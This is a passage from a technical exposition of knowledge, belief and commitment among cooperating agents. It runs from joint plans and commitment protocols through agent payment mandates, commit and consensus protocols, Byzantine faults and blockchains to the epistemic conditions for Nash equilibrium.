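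Because the proof is so direct, the result depends mainly on whether the requirement describes joint behaviour well. The requirement excludes the agents in the discount game, because A orders while believing there is only a 95 percent chance that B will order. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that in some broader kinds of cooperation, agents need not be sure that the others will do their part. The theorem also does not guarantee success, since Y would still have set her traps with all the required beliefs if Z really had been captured.

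The older claim still holds when agents must act simultaneously. The agents all need their beliefs about each other at the same moment, so they need ordinary common belief then. Action stamps therefore don't help the servers that switch encryption keys together.

A robot that requires common belief for every joint plan could cause harm, as another of their examples shows. After an earthquake, rescuers enter a collapsed building and prepare the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. Their work makes it more dangerous to leave before the roof is off. They expect the robot within three hours, but it arrives after about eight. The robot can't rule out that the rescuers have given up on it, so there is no common belief in the plan. If the robot requires common belief, everyone has to wait a week for heavier machinery, but it can start at once if it relies only on what the rescuers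 believed while they were preparing the roof.

The robot can ignore the rescuers' present doubts because the rescuers have already done their part. If the plan also required them to hold up a beam during the lifting, their doubts would matter, since they might not be there to hold it.

The definition also covers groups whose membership changes. Firefighters start work on a burning building before they know who else will come, and some leave while others are still arriving. Friedenberg and Halpern let the group be a role, such as "the firefighters at the scene", that different people fill at different times. The definition then concerns the beliefs of whoever belongs to the group when they act. Sellers' agents in a marketplace could share a plan in this way without a list of the group's members.

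### Obligations on a public record

Theories of shared belief have a further weakness when the agents are strangers. Levesque and colleagues note that suspicion at any level destroys a joint commitment, even if one agent merely believes that the other thinks it is suspicious. Agents also cannot directly check what other agents believe or intend.

Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, takes beliefs and intentions out of the definition. A commitment in this sense is a relation between two agents:

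C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome).

The debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition becomes true. When the seller's agent offers a book for $12, it creates

C(seller's agent, buyer's agent, the buyer's agent pays $12, the book arrives).

This commitment exists even if the seller's agent never intended to send the book. Its life can include the following steps:

| Step | What brings it about | Effect |
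|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The commitment begins |
| Detach | The condition becomes true | The debtor owes the outcome unconditionally |
| Discharge | The outcome becomes true | The commitment ends, fulfilled |
| Cancel | The debtor | The commitment ends |
| Release | The creditor | The commitment ends |
| Delegate | The debtor | Another agent becomes a debtor for the same outcome |
| Assign | The creditor | The debtor owes the outcome to another agent |

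A debtor violates a commitment if the condition comes true and the debtor never brings about the outcome. Cancelling the commitment after the condition comes true does not excuse the debtor, so a seller's agent may withdraw its offer before the buyer's agent pays but not afterwards. The debtor may also bring about the outcome before the condition comes true, as when a seller ships before payment.

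Singh adds an organisation in which the commitment arises. eBay, for example, can penalise a seller that does not ship. A team can also be such an organisation, and its members can owe it duties without sharing any common belief or even knowing who the other members are.

The agents still need some shared knowledge, such as a convention under which a message like "book, $12" counts as an offer. If the seller's agent means it as an offer and the buyer's agent takes it as information, they will keep different records.

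### When a cancellation crosses a payment

Agents that understand every message in the same way can still disagree about who owes what. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, call agents aligned if, whenever a creditor infers from its messages that a commitment holds, the debtor infers it too. Agents are misaligned, for example, if a buyer's agent expects a book that no other agent thinks it owes. The definition allows a debtor to infer a commitment that the creditor doesn't, since a seller's agent does no harm by thinking it owes a book nobody expects.

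Suppose the seller's agent cancels its offer of the book, but the cancellation is slow to arrive. The buyer's agent, still relying on the offer, pays in the meantime:

| Event | According to the seller's agent | According to the buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The offer arrives | It owes the book if the buyer's agent pays | The seller's agent owes the book if paid |
| The seller's agent sends a cancellation | It owes nothing | The seller's agent owes the book if paid |
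| The buyer's agent pays | It owes nothing | The seller's agent owes the book |
| The cancellation arrives | It owes nothing | The seller's agent owes the book, as the cancellation came too late |
| The payment arrives | It owes nothing, as the payment came too late | The seller's agent owes the book |

The two agents disagree because they saw the cancellation and the payment in opposite orders. The network delivered every message, and both agents reasoned correctly from what they saw.

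Acknowledgements could put the messages in a single order, but the seller's agent would then need the other side's approval to cancel its own offer. Chopra and Singh instead have the agents settle beforehand which message wins. If payment wins, the seller's agent must renew its commitment, now without conditions, when it receives a payment after cancelling. If cancellation wins, the buyer's agent must release the seller's agent when it receives a cancellation after paying. (It would need a separate commitment to get its money back.)

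When a payment and a cancellation cross, the rule for which takes precedence affects what the buyer's agent knows when it pays. If payment takes precedence and every message eventually arrives, the buyer's agent knows that the seller's agent will recognise the debt, even if a cancellation is already on its way. If cancellation takes precedence, the buyer's agent cannot rule out that a cancellation is about to undo the deal. Both rules also allow cheating. Under the first, the buyer's agent can pay after reading the cancellation and pretend that the messages crossed. Under the second, the seller's agent can cancel after receiving the money.

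Two further rules deal with other causes of disagreement:

- **Reports.** A creditor that learns that the condition is true must tell the debtor, and a debtor that learns that the outcome is true must tell the creditor. If Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake when the sky is clear, and she is in a basement, Bob has to tell her about the weather.
- **Repeated offers.** Resending an old offer has no effect. Otherwise, a rejection could cross a second copy of the offer, and only the buyer's agent would think that the offer still stood. To make the offer again, the seller's agent must give the payment and the book new identifying numbers.

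Chopra and Singh prove that their rules keep any number of agents aligned without any agent having to wait for another. The proof assumes that the network delivers every message and keeps each sender's messages to the same recipient in order. The proof guarantees alignment only when no messages are in transit and the agents have sent all the reports they owe. The agents cannot tell when this is the case, and in a busy marketplace it may never be. The agents' records can therefore be aligned without any agent knowing it.

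### Signed mandates for AI agents

Language-model agents usually make offers in ordinary language. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that this brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages were meant to avoid. Signed records in a fixed format can remove much of this ambiguity from a purchase.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open protocol for communication between agents. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as an extension of A2A that secures payments, so two agents could negotiate over A2A and use AP2 to record what the buyer has authorised. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, according to the documentation. It released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google has also donated AP2 to the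 FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives the buyer's agent the name "Shopping Agent". When the user is present, a card purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The merchant signs a checkout, which states what the user would be buying. Its signature signals that it will fulfil the order.
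2. The user reviews the checkout on a trusted screen that no language model controls, and signs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate approves the purchase and the Payment Mandate approves the payment.
3. The Shopping Agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and supplies a payment credential.
4. The Shopping Agent gives the merchant the credential and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant checks that the mandate matches the checkout it signed, and its payment processor takes the payment.
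5. The merchant issues a receipt for the Checkout Mandate and the processor issues one for the Payment Mandate.

In Singh's notation, the merchant's signature creates roughly C(merchant, user, payment for this checkout, the goods in it). The credential provider acts in step 3, before the merchant has seen the user's approval, so the parties do not have common belief in the purchase at that point. Each party needs only the right evidence and expectations when it acts, as with action-stamped common belief.

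A user who will be away can instead sign "open" mandates, which set limits such as "buy these shoes when the price drops below $100". When the Shopping Agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the others check them against the user's limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The expiry date, like the one in a joint persistent goal, ends the authorisation without anyone having to send a message.

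An agent could misuse an open mandate by making several purchases with it. To prevent this, the Shopping Agent must not present a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The rejection is a precondition for trying again, and the receipt lets the agent know that the precondition holds. If the receipt goes missing, an obedient agent has to wait, even though the merchant has already rejected the purchase. The rule gives less protection against a disobedient agent, because it relies on the Shopping Agent to comply, and that is the only party AP2 expects a language model to run.

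### What each party holds and knows

After a successful purchase, the parties can hold different records:

| Party | Records | What they show about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Both mandates and both receipts | The merchant accepted the purchase and the processor accepted the payment |
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate and its receipt | The user approved this checkout, or set limits that it meets |
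| Credential provider | Payment Mandate and its receipt | The user authorised the payment and the processor accepted it |
| Payment processor | Payment Mandate and its receipt | The user authorised payment for this particular checkout |

These records give knowledge only if nobody has stolen a signing key and the trusted screen showed the user the correct information. Otherwise they support at most a well-founded belief.

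Once the Shopping Agent has the merchant's receipt, it knows that the merchant knows of the user's approval. But the merchant cannot tell from these records whether the receipt arrived, so the completed purchase is not common knowledge. Alignment is less demanding than common knowledge. If the receipt is lost, the merchant recognises a debt that the Shopping Agent cannot yet confirm, which is the harmless kind of disagreement.

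A cancellation can still cause harm if the merchant withdraws a checkout just as the Shopping Agent sends the signed mandate for it. AP2 leaves changes to a checkout to the surrounding commerce protocol, which must therefore supply the rule for which message takes precedence. AP2 also does not yet cover one Shopping Agent passing its mandate to another, although its designers consider this possible in principle.

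To protect the user's privacy, the merchant keeps the record of what the user bought and the credential provider keeps the record of how the user paid. Both mandates refer to the checkout by the same hash, a short code computed from its contents, so the credential provider can tie the payment to one checkout without learning what is in it. The merchant must use a signature that includes randomness, to stop anyone from working out the contents by hashing likely orders.

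If the Shopping Agent loses its records, the full history of the purchase may be only distributed knowledge between the merchant and the payment companies. In a dispute, someone has to bring the records together and check that the hashes match. The matching records show what the user approved and what each party accepted, but not whether the goods arrived. A blockchain contract can tie payment to delivery for assets on its own ledger, but the mandates themselves do not, so a merchant can hold a valid mandate, issue a valid receipt and take the money without shipping the goods.

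## Commit protocols, consensus and shared ledgers

The generals could not guarantee a joint attack by messenger, but databases complete all-or-nothing transactions every day. When a bank moves money between accounts on two computers, either both record the transfer or neither does. Database designers achieve this by setting a weaker requirement than the generals had. The computers may finish at different times, and some may have to wait during a failure.

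*Distributed Recovery*, a chapter from a database textbook, sets out what such an *atomic commitment protocol* must achieve. Each agent votes yes or no, and can later decide either to commit or to abort:

1. All agents that decide make the same decision.
2. No agent can reverse its decision.
3. An agent may commit only if all the agents voted yes.
4. If all vote yes and nothing fails, they commit.
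5. Once all failures have ended and no new ones occur for long enough, every agent decides.

These conditions let one agent commit while another is still waiting, as long as the other never aborts. Only the fifth condition ensures that the other will also commit, and it applies only after the failures have ended. If failures always end, one agent's decision to commit is eventual common knowledge.

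### Two-phase commit, message by message

The most popular protocol of this kind is two-phase commit. In the first phase a coordinator collects votes, and in the second it announces the decision. Suppose the marketplace operator's agent coordinates the sale between the buyer's agent and the seller's agent, and has no vote of its own. If both sides are ready, the messages have these effects:

| Message | What the recipient now knows | What it does not know |
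|---|---|---|
| The operator's agent asks both agents to vote | A vote is under way | Whether the other side is ready |
| The buyer's agent reserves the money and votes yes | The buyer's side is ready | Whether the seller's side is ready |
| The seller's agent reserves the goods and votes yes | Both sides are ready | Whether its decision will reach them |
| The operator's agent records "commit" and tells the buyer's agent | Both voted yes, and the operator's agent knows it | Whether the seller's agent has heard |
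| The operator's agent tells the seller's agent | Both voted yes, and the operator's agent knows it | Whether the buyer's agent has heard |

At the end, everyone knows that both agents voted yes, but neither trading agent knows that the other knows this. The buyer's agent can still pay safely as soon as it hears the decision, because the seller's agent gave up its right to withdraw when it voted yes. If the seller's agent had voted no, it could have aborted at once, and the operator's agent would have told the buyer's agent to abort too.

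The agents must also remember their promises after a crash. Each trading agent writes its yes vote to permanent storage before sending it, and the operator's agent records its decision to commit before announcing it. If the operator's agent announced the decision first and crashed before recording it, it would find no record of the decision when it restarted and would abort, even though the buyer's agent might already have paid.

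### Blocked after voting yes

An agent that has not yet voted can abort if the request to vote never comes. The operator's agent can also abort if a vote fails to arrive in time. But suppose the buyer's agent votes yes and then loses contact with everyone. It cannot tell these two runs apart:

```
seller voted yes,                         seller voted no,
operator committed  ---buyer's agent---   operator aborted
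```

In the first run, the seller's agent may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer's agent must not withdraw. In the second, the buyer's agent must not pay. By the knowledge-of-preconditions principle, it must therefore neither withdraw nor pay. It is *blocked*, and the money stays reserved until it regains contact.

If the buyer's agent has lost contact only with the operator's agent, it can ask the seller's agent for help. If the seller's agent has heard the decision, it can pass it on. If it has not voted, it can abort and report that. But if it has also voted yes and heard nothing, both agents are blocked. They can tell each other that they voted yes, but one vote may have arrived too late, so that the operator's agent aborted before it crashed. The decision is therefore not even distributed knowledge between the two of them.

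According to *Distributed Recovery*, any atomic commitment protocol may block an agent if communication can fail or if all the agents can crash at once. To avoid any period of uncertainty, an agent would have to cast its vote and learn everyone else's at the same instant.

### The least knowledge needed to commit

Hadzilacos (1987), in *A knowledge theoretic analysis of atomic commitment protocols*, worked out how much an agent must know before it commits. In two-phase commit, agent i commits if and only if

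K_i(all voted yes),

and no correct protocol can manage with less. Kempster (2000), in *Modelling, Analysing and Model Checking Commit Protocols*, sets out the proof, which in effect applies the knowledge-of-preconditions principle to the third condition above.

If agents can crash but messages always get through, a protocol can avoid blocking the survivors. Hadzilacos shows that an agent must then know more before it commits:

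K_i E(all voted yes),

where E covers the agents that have not crashed. To see why, suppose the buyer's agent pays as soon as it hears the decision, and then both it and the operator's agent crash before the seller's agent hears anything. The seller's agent cannot tell whether the others committed or aborted, so it is blocked. If the buyer's agent had instead waited until it knew that every surviving agent knew of the yes votes, a seller's agent that did not know of them could conclude that nobody had committed. It could then safely withdraw.

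Three-phase commit adds a round of messages to provide this extra level. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes how the coordinator first sends a "pre-commit" message and records a decision to commit only after all the agents have acknowledged that message. But Hadzilacos also proves that no protocol can avoid blocking if communication can fail, so the extra round does not help a buyer's agent whose link is down.

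The analysis also shows that committing a transaction among n agents takes at least 2(n − 1) messages, or four for the three agents in the sale. The protocol above used six. Linear two-phase commit needs only four, because the votes travel along a line of agents and the decision travels back. Kempster points out that the model is limited because crashed agents never recover in it.

### The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem

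Three-phase commit works only if the survivors can tell which agents have crashed. If messages can take arbitrarily long, they cannot distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson prove in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that this uncertainty alone prevents any protocol from guaranteeing agreement.

In their model, two or more agents follow programs without randomness. Each starts with 0 or 1 and may make one irrevocable decision, again 0 or 1. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but with no limit on the delay. The agents have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect a crash. A protocol is *partially correct* if

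- no reachable situation contains two different decisions;
- each of 0 and 1 is the decision in some reachable situation.

A consensus protocol is *totally correct in spite of one fault* if, in addition, at least one agent decides in every run where at most one agent stops and the others receive all messages sent to them. The theorem is that no such protocol exists.

The proof assumes such a protocol exists and constructs a run in which no agent ever decides. A situation is *open* if the agents could still decide on either value.

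1. Some starting situation is open. Otherwise, changing the agents' starting values one at a time would at some point change the result from 0 to 1. The agent whose value changed might stop before it did anything, and the others would then decide the same way in both cases, which is a contradiction.
2. From any open situation, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the situation open. Otherwise, the result would at some point depend on the order in which a single agent, A, took two steps. (If two different agents took the steps, their order would make no difference.) But A might stop just then, and the others would have to decide without knowing which step A took first. If A was only slow, its steps could still lead to the opposite result.
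3. Repeating this delivers every message without ever settling the result.

No agent stops in the run that this produces. The mere possibility that one has stopped is enough to keep the others from deciding.

The theorem resembles the result about the generals, but the two differ in what can fail and in what the agents must achieve:

| | Coordinated attack | Fischer–Lynch–Paterson |
|---|---|---|
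| What can fail | Messages can get lost, but the generals are reliable | One agent can stop, but every message to a working agent arrives |
| What the agents must do | Attack together or not at all | Decide on the same value, at any time, and a stopped agent need not decide |
| What is impossible | Any attack, even when every message arrives | A guarantee that the agents always decide |

The agents may decide at different times, so they do not need the common knowledge of the decision that simultaneous consensus requires. They can still reach agreement in many runs.

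### Delays that end, majorities and coin tosses

One way round the theorem is to assume a limit on message delays. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, consider two cases. In the first, the limit always holds but nobody knows what it is. In the second, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown time onwards, and messages may get lost before then. Their protocols never let working agents disagree, however badly the network performs, and bring them to a decision once the limit holds.

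Such protocols can use *quorums*, groups large enough that any two of them overlap. Suppose five agents must agree on a price and up to two of them may crash. An agent that wants to propose a price must first consult three agents, counting itself, and a price wins when three agents have accepted it. Any two groups of three share a member, so if three agents have accepted 20, any agent that later wants to propose a price will hear about the 20 and must propose it again. Once the first proposer has received the three acceptances, it knows that no other price can win, even if no other agent knows this yet.

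Four agents would not be enough to tolerate two crashes. If the network split them into two pairs, each pair would have to decide without hearing from the other, since the other pair might have crashed. The pairs could then choose different prices. In general, tolerating t crashes on such a network requires at least 2t + 1 agents.

Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, use this method to replace the single coordinator in two-phase commit. Their protocol, Paxos Commit, has 2F + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as F + 1 of them are working. Two-phase commit is the case F = 0, where the only coordinator's crash can stop the protocol. With three coordinators, the sale can go ahead if one crashes, but the protocol needs more messages. The trading agents can have backups too. *The Computer System Trail* often recommends two-phase commit among groups of backup computers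 over three-phase commit. A buyer's agent that is cut off from everyone after voting yes still has to wait.

Another way round the theorem is to let agents toss coins. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gives a protocol that reaches a decision with probability 1 as long as a majority of the agents keep running. The agents can still go on forever without deciding, but only if the coin tosses never come out favourably. The protocol works even against an adversary that controls the delays and knows everything about the system. By contrast, Varghese and Lynch's protocol for random coordinated attack needed a key hidden from the adversary, and the agents could still disagree because that adversary could destroy messages. A survey, *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, also lists failure detectors, services that tell agents which others seem to have crashed, as a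 way round the theorem.

### Agents that lie

Unlike a crashed agent, which sends nothing, a Byzantine agent can tell different agents different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that three agents cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is Byzantine and they cannot sign their messages.

Suppose the operator's agent tells the other two either to complete a sale or to withdraw. If both trading agents are honest, they must do the same thing. If the operator's agent is honest, every honest trading agent must do what it says. Now suppose the buyer's agent hears "complete" from the operator's agent, while the seller's agent reports that it heard "withdraw". There are three ways in which one liar could produce these messages:

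```
seller's agent lies ---buyer--- operator's agent lies ---seller--- buyer's agent lies
```

In the first case, the buyer's agent must obey the honest operator's agent, so it completes. It cannot tell the second case from the first, so it completes there too. In the third case, the seller's agent must obey the instruction to withdraw, and because it cannot tell the second case from the third, it withdraws in both. The two honest agents therefore do opposite things in the second case.

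The same argument shows that tolerating B Byzantine agents takes at least

N = 3B + 1

agents. If 3B agents were enough, each of three agents could simulate B of them, and the three could then cope with one liar.

Four agents are enough to tolerate one liar if every message sent arrives and agents can detect a missing one. With a courier's agent added, the three recipients can tell each other what they heard from the operator's agent and follow the majority. If the courier's agent lies, the buyer's agent still has two true reports out of three. If the operator's agent lies, the other three are honest and all see the same three reports, so they reach the same result. Lamport and colleagues prove that the number of agents needed stays the same even if honest agents only have to act within 10 minutes of each other.

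Signatures prevent an agent from misreporting what another one said. If the seller's agent could show the signed instruction to withdraw, the buyer's agent would know that the operator's agent had signed two contradictory instructions. But how much signatures help depends on the network. Dwork and colleagues compare the smallest groups that can tolerate B faulty agents:

| Fault | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or not yet in force |
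|---|---|---|
| Crashes | No minimum | 2B + 1 |
| Lies, with signatures | No minimum | 3B + 1 |
| Lies, without signatures | 3B + 1 | 3B + 1 |

With three agents and one possible liar, an agent on a slow network can wait to hear from only two agents, counting itself, because the liar may stay silent. Two groups of two may share only the liar, which can sign a different value for each. With four agents and one possible liar, an agent can wait for three, and any two groups of three share at least two agents, at least one of which is honest.

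These thresholds limit the number of faulty agents, so they are of little use when all the agents are likely to fail together. If ten agents run the same language model, a message that misleads one may mislead them all. Agents can also reach agreement based on false reports. A seller's agent can lie by voting yes when the warehouse is empty, and the others will then agree to a sale that cannot happen.

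### What a blockchain lets agents know

The agents discussed so far have known who belongs to the group. On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, agents join and leave, and nobody knows for certain who is honest. Each agent keeps its own copy of a ledger, which is a sequence of transactions whose latest entries may still change. In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, Halpern and Pass (2017) ask what an honest agent knows when it sees a contract in its copy.

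Call an entry *settled* for an agent if at least T entries follow it in the agent's ledger. Halpern and Pass consider two guarantees:

- **T-consistency.** If the ledger up to some entry is settled for one honest agent, every honest agent's ledger begins with the same entries from then on.
- **Δ-weak growth.** If one honest agent's ledger has a certain length, every honest agent's ledger is at least that long from Δ later onwards.

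T-consistency alone does not ensure that a contract settled for one honest agent becomes settled for the others. If a contract is settled for the buyer's agent, the seller's agent has it too, but perhaps among its last T entries. If its ledger never grows, the seller's agent will never know that the contract is permanent. Weak growth rules this out. If T is 6, Δ is 10 minutes and the contract is settled for the buyer's agent at noon, it is settled for every honest agent from 12:10 onwards, including one that joins at 3 o'clock.

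The knowledge this gives is a form of epsilon-common knowledge that also covers newcomers. Let Fφ mean "from Δ later onwards, every honest agent knows φ". Then φ is Δ-□-common knowledge (the box stands for "from then on") if

Fφ, FFφ, FFFφ, ...

all hold. As with the beliefs of possibly faulty agents, "knows φ" means here that the agent knows that φ is true if it is honest. The fact φ is "this part of my ledger is settled", which each agent reads as a statement about its own copy.

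Halpern and Pass prove that two properties of a protocol are equivalent. The first is that once part of the ledger is settled for one honest agent, it is settled for all honest agents after a delay of Δ and remains so. The second is that whenever part of the ledger is settled for an honest agent, this is Δ-□-common knowledge among the honest agents. A protocol that satisfies T-consistency and Δ-weak growth has both properties.

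Bitcoin's protocol provides these guarantees only with high probability, and only if, roughly speaking, most participants are honest and the difficulty of adding entries suits the network's delays. Halpern and Pass therefore allow a fraction ε of runs to be bad, whatever the adversary's strategy, and define the agents' knowledge as what must be true if the run is good. The probability applies at the start of a run, and an agent might later see evidence that the protocol has failed and no longer have reason to rely on the ledger.

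### Contracts that the ledger can support

Whether this knowledge is enough depends on the contract. Halpern and Pass describe two players who should sign a contract after some event, such as a payment deposit, appears on the ledger. Both gain if they sign before a deadline set at least 2Δ after the event is settled on a judge's ledger. A player who signs alone, or without the event, suffers an infinite loss.

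It is an equilibrium for each player to sign as soon as the event is settled on its own ledger. With Δ at 10 minutes, they sign within 10 minutes of each other and meet a 20-minute deadline. They don't need to message each other to check readiness, because each knows from the ledger's guarantees that the other will soon see the event.

In this game the players sign outside the ledger. If they have to sign by adding an entry to it, the two guarantees are not enough, because neither ensures that a new entry gets in. The protocol also needs *liveness*, which means that an honest agent's entry appears within a fixed time. If the deadline is a number of blocks (batches of entries) rather than a time, the protocol also needs a limit on the ledger's growth. Otherwise, other transactions could fill the ledger and keep a signature out until the deadline has passed.

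With these additions, the ledger shows whether both players signed in time, so they no longer need a judge. But Δ-□-common knowledge does not allow them to act at exactly the same moment. For that they would also need something like a shared clock and a contract that takes effect at noon.

### Smart contracts as commitment devices

The players in this game sign because it is in their interest, and the ledger only gives them information. A *smart contract*, which is a program on a blockchain, can also hold assets and transfer them according to fixed rules. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* discusses automated contracts alongside other ways for agents to bind themselves, such as putting their reputation at stake or handing the decision to a trusted third party.

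Suppose the buyer's agent is buying a digital ticket that exists on the same ledger as the payment. It deposits the money in a smart contract, and the seller's agent deposits the ticket. If both deposits arrive by the deadline, the contract swaps them. Otherwise, it returns any deposit it received. One entry in the ledger carries out both transfers, so no honest agent can have a settled record of one without the other. The agents have given up control of their assets, much as they did by voting yes in two-phase commit, but a trading agent that crashes after its deposit no longer holds up the sale.

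The contract cannot, however, observe whether a lamp in a warehouse has shipped. Somebody has to report the delivery, and the contract will pay even if the report is false. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a credible commitment may still rely on inputs that do not reflect the state of the world.

What agents can learn from the ledger is therefore uneven:

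| The ledger makes public | The ledger leaves private |
|---|---|
| The contract's rules | Each agent's instructions and highest acceptable price |
| The deposits and when they arrived | Whether goods outside the ledger exist |
| The transfers that the contract has made | Side deals, and whether two accounts belong to one agent |

Public rules let other agents know a strategy, as a player needed to for the finesse in Hanabi. But the ledger can also reveal information too early. A *block producer* chooses which waiting transactions to add next and in what order, so it can see what other agents are about to do and act first. Suppose a token is on sale for $10 and the buyer's agent submits an order to buy it for up to $12. The producer can place its own purchase ahead of the order, buy the token for $10 and sell it to the buyer's agent for $12. This is called front-running. In an auction where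 the winner pays the second-highest bid, someone who sees bids of $100 and $60 can add a false bid of $99 to raise the winner's price from $60 to $99.

Cryptography can hide a bid until others can no longer exploit it. The buyer's agent first publishes a code computed from its bid and a random number, then reveals both numbers after bidding closes. Until the reveal, everyone knows that the agent has made a bid and cannot change it, but not how much it bid. The contract may also need to hold a deposit, in case the agent refuses to reveal a bid it regrets.

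A smart contract binds the assets it holds, but agents may also want to bind their behaviour, for instance by proving that they run a particular program. Sun and colleagues describe two ways to enforce such a promise. One is a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the promised program. In 2023, such proofs could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. The models behind today's agents are far larger. The other way is to watch for violations and penalise them, which adds less overhead but works only if the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. A deposit of $1,000 would not deter an agent that could make $1 million by breaking its promise once. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which attackers exploited such an imbalance, causing a loss of $20 million.

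Proving how an agent behaves can also conflict with privacy. Some methods for getting learning agents to cooperate assume that each can inspect the other's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company may refuse to reveal these and ask a mediator to vouch for its agent instead. The mediator could take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose it. Agents that foresee this may go back to guessing each other's behaviour from past actions, and lose some of the gains from cooperation. Cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim being proved could remove the need for a mediator, but they require extra computation.

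Most of this evidence comes from trading programs on blockchains rather than language-model agents, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that build or invest in blockchains. Sun and colleagues call for tests of whether AI agents can coordinate through such devices. They also warn that an unbreakable contract may still be a bad deal. In earlier experiments they cite, agents learned to propose contracts that gave the proposer almost all the gains from cooperation and left the other side barely better off than with no contract.

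## What self-interested agents must know to rely on a commitment

Most promises between agents aren't enforced by a smart contract. If the seller's agent would gain by breaking its promise, the buyer's agent has to work out whether it will. If the agreed choices form an equilibrium (in full, a *Nash equilibrium*), as the two rules in the discount game did, no agent could gain by being the only one to break the agreement. Rational agents can then keep it without enforcement, as long as each expects the others to keep it too.

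*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that two players need much less than common knowledge to reach an equilibrium, though many economists had thought common knowledge was necessary. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the other will do. Each choice is then a best reply to the other, so the two choices form an equilibrium, even if neither player knows that the other knows its choice.

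Players often can only assign probabilities to each other's choices. Aumann and Brandenburger call these probabilities *conjectures*. In their first theorem, each of two players knows both players' payoffs, knows that both are rational and knows the other's conjecture, where to "know" something is to give it probability 1. The conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that every action one player thinks the other might take is a best reply to the other's own conjecture.

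For example, the seller's agent may send a genuine product or a cheap copy, and the buyer's agent may trust the seller or pay to check the parcel:

| | Buyer's agent trusts | Buyer's agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine product | Seller 2, buyer 3 | Seller 2, buyer 2 |
| Cheap copy | Seller 4, buyer −3 | Seller 0, buyer −1 |

If the buyer's agent thought there was a 10 percent chance of a copy, it would expect 2.4 from trusting and 1.7 from checking, so it would trust. The seller's agent knows all this, so it would be certain of being trusted and would send a copy. The buyer's agent knows that the seller's agent is certain of this, so it would expect a copy for sure, which contradicts its 10 percent estimate. The only conjectures that avoid such a contradiction are that the buyer's agent sees a one-third chance of a copy and the seller's agent sees a one-half chance of a check.

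The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the buyer's agent thinks the seller's agent might take a certain action, that action must be a best reply to the seller's conjecture, because the buyer's agent knows the seller's conjecture and payoffs and knows that the seller's agent is rational. The same holds with the roles reversed. One level of knowledge is enough, whereas each further step of the unravelling in the electronic mail game needed another layer of certainty about rationality.

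Knowing what another player thinks is a strong requirement, but Aumann and Brandenburger describe a car buyer who meets it after seeing the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. The theorem also does not guarantee a good result. In the example's equilibrium, the buyer's agent expects a copy a third of the time.

### Why three players need more

With three players, each player's conjecture covers the combined actions of the other two, which the player may think are linked. Aumann and Brandenburger's second theorem therefore also requires that the players have a common prior (the same starting probabilities, as in Aumann's agreement theorem) and that their conjectures be common knowledge. Any two players then expect the same of the third, and these expectations form a Nash equilibrium.

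One of their counterexamples shows why knowing each other's conjectures is no longer enough. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins 1 if they match, and Colin wins 1 if they differ. Matt can bet on a match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong, or take a safe 2. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails with equal probability, so they match half the time and Matt takes the safe 2.

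We can picture the players' information as follows. Chance puts the game in one of three rooms. In each room, all four combinations of heads and tails are equally likely. Rowena and Colin know which room they are in, but Matt receives only a letter, which depends on the room and on whether they matched:

| Room | Probability | Matt's letter if they matched | Matt's letter if they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
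| 1 | 36/52 | A | Z |
| 2 | 12/52 | B | A |
| 3 | 4/52 | C | B |

Suppose Rowena and Colin are in room 2 and have matched, so Matt has letter B. He could also have received B if they were in room 3 and had differed, but that is a third as likely. He therefore puts the probability that they matched at 3/4, expects 2.25 from betting, and bets. Rowena and Colin know that he has A or B, and either letter would lead him to the same conjecture. So everyone knows everyone's conjecture, and it is common knowledge that all three are rational. All three also agree on what to expect from each player separately, with Rowena and Colin each equally likely to choose heads or tails. Yet betting is not a best reply to two independent players who each choose heads half the time.

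Matt's conjecture is not common knowledge, because he thinks they may be in room 3. In that room, Rowena would think that he might have letter C and be certain of a match, so he does not know that she knows his conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger note that adding more rooms gives the players any finite number of levels of knowledge, and their conjectures still do not form an equilibrium.

In every case where the conjectures are common knowledge, Rowena has the same conjecture about the others, whether she chooses heads or tails. With a common prior, this makes her choice statistically independent of theirs, and the same is true of Colin's and Matt's choices. Matt can then no longer think a match more likely than the separate probabilities of Rowena's and Colin's choices imply. Without a common prior, he could believe that a match has probability 3/4, and all three could have common knowledge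 of this disagreement without it ever going away.

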